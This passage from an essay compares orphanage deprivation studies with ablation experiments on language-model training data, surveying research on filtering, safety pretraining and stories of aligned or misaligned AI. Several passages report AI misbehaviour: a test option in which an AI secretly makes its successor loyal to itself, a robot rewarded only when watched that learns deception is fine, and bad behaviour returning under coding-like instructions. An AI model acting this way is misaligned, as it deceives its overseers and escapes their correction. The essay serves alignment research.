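- **The size of the effects.** A difference between fostered and institutional children depends on how bad the institutions were and how good the foster homes were, and we have no way to convert it into a quantity of training data.
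- **Recovery.** Many adoptees improved in a new family, and others had problems for decades. Neither fact tells us whether more training would change an AI's values, because a family cannot adjust a child's brain directly and developers can adjust a network.
- **The signs of trouble.** Being equally friendly to everyone is a worrying sign in a four-year-old. In a chatbot it is normal, and usually what the developers intended.

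### How language models differ from children

Neither Byrnes nor Goertzel was writing mainly about language models, since both expect AGI to come from another kind of system. But language models are the AI that most people use, and they fit the comparison with orphans especially badly.

Babies in Romanian orphanages heard little conversation, whereas a language model learns from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, including many descriptions of people comforting a child, keeping a promise or feeling ashamed. The model has a great deal of information about human relationships but has never had one. No child has ever been in that position, so we can't use the deprivation studies to predict its effects.

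Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, which he attributes to their imitation of people who have it. Optimists take this as a reason to hope that such systems will keep behaving decently. Pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side. But the behaviour counts against the simplest version of the argument from innate drives, because something that looks like human decency has appeared in a system that has no human drives and that nobody programmed line by line to behave this way. It does not show that the system has human values, since imitation could produce the same behaviour without them.

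The writing also includes plenty of cruelty. A model trained only to predict text should be able to continue a tyrant's speech as readily as a nurse's letter, so it has to learn about many people's values without adopting any of them. This gives it knowledge of values, but a person can have a lot of that knowledge without caring about anyone.

Language models have no known counterpart to infancy. A baby's first year is special because the baby is helpless, its brain is growing quickly, and it is coming to prefer particular people. A model early in training has none of these features and is just worse at predicting text than it will be later. Some kinds of text might still have a more lasting effect during a particular period of training than they would later, but we would have to discover this by experimenting on models, for example by removing one kind of training data.

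Developers also train a model again after it has learned to predict text. They show it examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. This can supply something missing from the first stage or suppress something the model learned there. Adoption is the nearest equivalent for a child, but adoptive parents can only offer new experiences, and they can't control what the child finds rewarding.

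That control is an advantage, but rewards can teach something the developers did not intend. Byrnes gives the example of someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He would expect the robot to want people to notice it following the rules, but to take no pride in following them and have no objection to deceiving anyone. A child can learn the same lesson from a parent who praises her only when they see her behaving well. But according to Byrnes, most children also have a drive that makes imagined approval feel good, which the robot lacks.

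## Can the missing-input experiment be run on AI models?

Researchers can choose exactly what text a language model is trained on, so they can run an experiment that nobody could run on children. They train two models with the same design, computing budget and amount of text, but leave one kind of text out of the second model's training. Removing one component and leaving the rest unchanged is called an ablation.

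Researchers usually remove the input from the pretraining data, the text a model first learns to predict. For example, they might remove every passage in which somebody comforts a person who is upset. If a model trained without those passages later behaved more callously than one trained with them, the researchers would naturally suspect that the missing passages were the cause.

Such an experiment avoids the worst problems of the orphanage studies. No parent or official chooses which model is deprived of the input, so there is no selection bias. Both models can start from the same random settings and train on their shared documents in the same order, which makes them more alike than identical twins. Removing documents about comfort from a model's training data also doesn't introduce the hunger and ear infections that confound studies of deprived children.

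### The controls a sound test needs

Researchers should control for general damage by training a third model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. In an invented example, the model trained on all the text scores 80 on a test of concern for others, the model trained without the comfort passages scores 60, and the third model scores 74. Removing that much text of any kind lowers the score by six points, so the content of the comfort passages accounts for the other 14.

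Matching the amount of text is not quite enough, because equal amounts may not be equally useful. A page of conversation probably teaches more about people than a page of football results. The researcher should also test reading, reasoning and general knowledge, in case the model trained without examples of comfort does worse on those too.

The researcher should then give the missing text back to one copy of the deprived model and the same amount of unrelated text to another copy, because any extra training might help. She should repeat the experiment with different random starting settings. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. With only one run of each kind, she could mistake an unusual run for an effect of the missing text.

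| Control | Nearest counterpart in studies of children |
|---|---|
| Remove an equal amount of unrelated text | Children with another hardship but a family, such as the malnourished infants in Barbados |
| Test general ability | IQ tests |
| Restore the missing text later | Adoption, or younger companions for isolated monkeys |
| Repeat the training | More children, and more than one institution in each condition |

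The most careful experiment so far is about grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models, each with 67 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they estimated which sentences most influenced a model's grasp of the rule. They set aside the sentences that directly showed the rule and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the text. For control models, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar vocabulary.

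The models that lost the influential sentences did worse than the controls on every rule, with all five sets of starting settings. Their accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than the controls' did. The damage was also specific, since removing the sentences that mattered for one rule typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points. No study has shown that losing a caregiver has such specific effects.

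### Removing knowledge

Larger experiments usually have a practical purpose, such as making a model safer to release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to produce models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first used a keyword filter to remove about 8 per cent of the documents from the main part of pretraining, and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total number of tokens the same.

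The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous biology, and no better than chance on one kind of question. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, so they lacked particular knowledge rather than the ability to understand biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, and it was slow to return. The models had lost 8 per cent of the main pretraining text, or roughly 40 billion tokens, so they got back less than 1 per cent of that amount, although much of the lost text was probably harmless. Their slow recovery is therefore weak evidence of permanent damage, as a deprived child's would be after a weekend with a foster family.

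A model can also learn to behave well on a subject it knows little about. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data piece by piece instead of deleting whole documents. For their largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing budget by a factor of about 7,000. They could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions.

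### Why removing bad examples can backfire

Values are more like behavioral tendencies than lists of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but poorly against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the web, then gave every model ordinary safety training. Next, they briefly trained the models on maths problems, because such training tends to weaken the effects of safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

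| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus riskier text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful examples made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They based their approach on how children are taught about dangerous subjects, gradually and with explanations.

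The moral education consisted of articles about why particular acts are wrong, which makes it the part most like an upbringing. Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain, but by their own figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, and the refusals lowered it by 8.5. The comparison also lacks a model trained on an equal amount of new text about another subject. On standard tests of ability, the models trained on all the safety material did about as well as the ordinary model.

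Similarly, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write insults but also worse at recognising them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, to the training data of models with about a billion parameters. The posts made up 0 to 25 per cent of the text, and the researchers trained two models on each mixture.

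The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more toxic its writing was. But when Li and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity to discourage toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. They found that the models trained on 4chan text represented toxicity more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress. They held the amount of clean text constant, so the models with the most 4chan text were also trained on about 28 per cent more text overall. A model trained on the same amount of extra clean text would have been a useful control.

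### Stories about good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested one tendency, misaligned behavior, more directly. They suspected that models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AI behaving badly, so they trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their text about AI. They then put each model in the position of an AI assistant and gave it two options, one of them misaligned. For example, the misaligned option for an AI designing its successor was to secretly make the successor loyal to itself.

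| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the added stories | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last two models are good controls for each other because both were trained on about the same amount of invented text about the same kinds of dilemma. The large gap between them must therefore come mostly from what the AI did in the stories. The good stories also helped with dilemmas they had not covered.

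The size of the problem in the unfiltered model is less certain. Guessing between two options would produce misaligned choices half the time, so the model's rate of 45 per cent could mean that it often could not tell which option was the misaligned one. But this does not easily explain why filtering helped, since the filtered model did no better on tests of general ability (an average of 0.48, compared with 0.49).

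The good stories lowered the model's average ability to 0.45 and its score on a test of easy science questions from 0.85 to 0.74. Tice and colleagues call the drop minor, which seems generous for the science questions. But general damage should push a model's choices towards guessing, and this model's choices moved far away from guessing.

Each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers trained only one of each. The 270 small models in the grammar experiment took about 5,700 hours altogether. At present, researchers can rarely repeat training runs with large models.

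A cheaper approach is to continue pretraining a finished model. *Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026) did this with 12 million tokens, including documents about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another. Before the extra training, a 70-billion-parameter model made 70 harmful decisions out of 300 in a test about using natural resources and feeding people. Afterwards it made none.

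Northen and Wang's control text matched the ecological text in length, style and pattern of reasoning, but left out living things. They tested the effect of each text on a smaller model, using 40 scenarios that each had an option that protected everyone. The model chose that option 55 per cent of the time before any extra training, 42.5 per cent after the control text and 82.5 per cent after the ecological text. This is good evidence that the content mattered, although it comes from a single run. Their test of general ability had only 50 questions, so it would have missed moderate damage.

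It is weaker evidence about values because the documents also teach that AI benefits from nature, for example as a source of ideas for new materials and algorithms. A model might spare a forest because the forest may be useful to AI, without caring about the forest for its own sake.

### Adding the missing text later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, come closest to a restoration experiment. They started training 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text only, then added the safety material from Maini and colleagues after 20 per cent of pretraining, after 60 per cent, or not at all. Another model had this material from the start.

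At the end of pretraining, the model that never got the material was the least safe and the two that got it late were the safest, so a long early gap did no obvious harm. After later training on maths problems, the model that had started getting it at 20 per cent did best. General ability hardly differed, with averages between 35.6 and 37.2 per cent.

The best starting time also depended on how the researchers generated the answers. An early start was better when they used a method that discards text the model itself is likely to flag as harmful. Models that started later had also been trained on less safety material in total, though more material did not consistently make them safer. The researchers sampled answers repeatedly but did not repeat the training, so the differences could partly reflect chance variation in training.

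Tice and colleagues also tried adding their good stories only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining. After all later training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on the stories throughout pretraining. Neither experiment found anything like the six-month threshold in the Romanian adoptees.

### Does later training erase the difference?

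Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training (later training with examples and ratings). When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good stories. But the model trained on bad stories now did better than the unfiltered one, despite its worse start.

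Post-training sometimes hides a difference made in pretraining without removing it. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, all the models seemed about equally safe after safety training. Further training on maths problems then nearly quadrupled the rate at which harmful requests succeeded with the ordinary model, but raised it only slightly for the model with safety material in its pretraining. Researchers who tested only before the maths training would have concluded that pretraining made no difference. Similarly, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that further training quickly erased a habit of checking for unsafe content if the model had learned it only in post-training, but not if the model had also learned it in pretraining.

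Good behaviour in a standard test can be misleading too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers had trained to misbehave and then trained on examples of good behaviour. The models improved on ordinary questions, but the bad behaviour came back when the instructions resembled those for a coding task.

Later training can also weaken good traits. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) used text about compassion for animals late in the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model, and ordinary helpfulness training then reduced the effect. Moral knowledge may last better than moral behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that one model's internal representation of moral distinctions formed during pretraining and survived post-training, while its habit of refusing harmful requests mostly developed after pretraining.

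Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, and pretraining on the good stories did not prevent this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining mixture in a simplified artificial setting and found little effect on how widely such behaviour spread.

### What a filter leaves behind

Deciding what to remove is hard because models can also learn from indirect examples. In the grammar experiment, the models learned mainly from related sentences. Sentences that directly showed a rule never made up more than about a third of the most influential ones, and usually far less. Similarly, a model might learn a lot about comfort from a story about a neighbour who brings soup to a widow, even if nobody in it says a comforting word.

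Filters also miss some relevant text. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filter missed. *Under the Influence* (2026), which filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, asks whether models in earlier experiments had worked out the missing rules or learned them from examples left in the data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers removed the harmful actions from a set of examples, but models trained on the rest still picked up the bad tendency, apparently from subtler patterns in the text.

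If a model trained without passages about comfort still seemed kind, we would not know whether it had managed without that input or had found it elsewhere in the training text. A stricter filter could remove everything about grief, friendship and family, but that would take out most fiction and much ordinary conversation. The model would probably become worse at understanding people in general, and as with the Romanian orphanages, the researcher could not separate the effect of the missing input from the effect of general damage.

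Models trained only on old text show how hard it is to isolate one missing input. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) put moral questions to a 13-billion-parameter model trained on nothing published after 1929. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes smaller models trained on Polish text from before 1918, which produced antisemitic passages typical of the period when prompted with a phrase about Jews in Galicia. The absence of some later moral idea is not the only possible explanation for what these models write, because they also lacked a century of science, news and ordinary life, and the old text contained plenty of prejudice for them to learn.

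### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments removed text about comfort or care, and none measured anything close to guilt. They mostly counted refusals or choices between written options, which are only weak evidence of concern. A better test might be to give a model a long task and see whether it helps a person in trouble when helping would lower its score and nothing suggests that anyone is watching. A model that helped might still only be imitating what a kind person would do.

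Even a perfect ablation would not settle what children need, because it would only remove passages about comfort from a model's training text, while the babies in Bucharest lacked someone to pick them up. Removing those passages is more like never telling a child stories about mothers than like taking the child's mother away.
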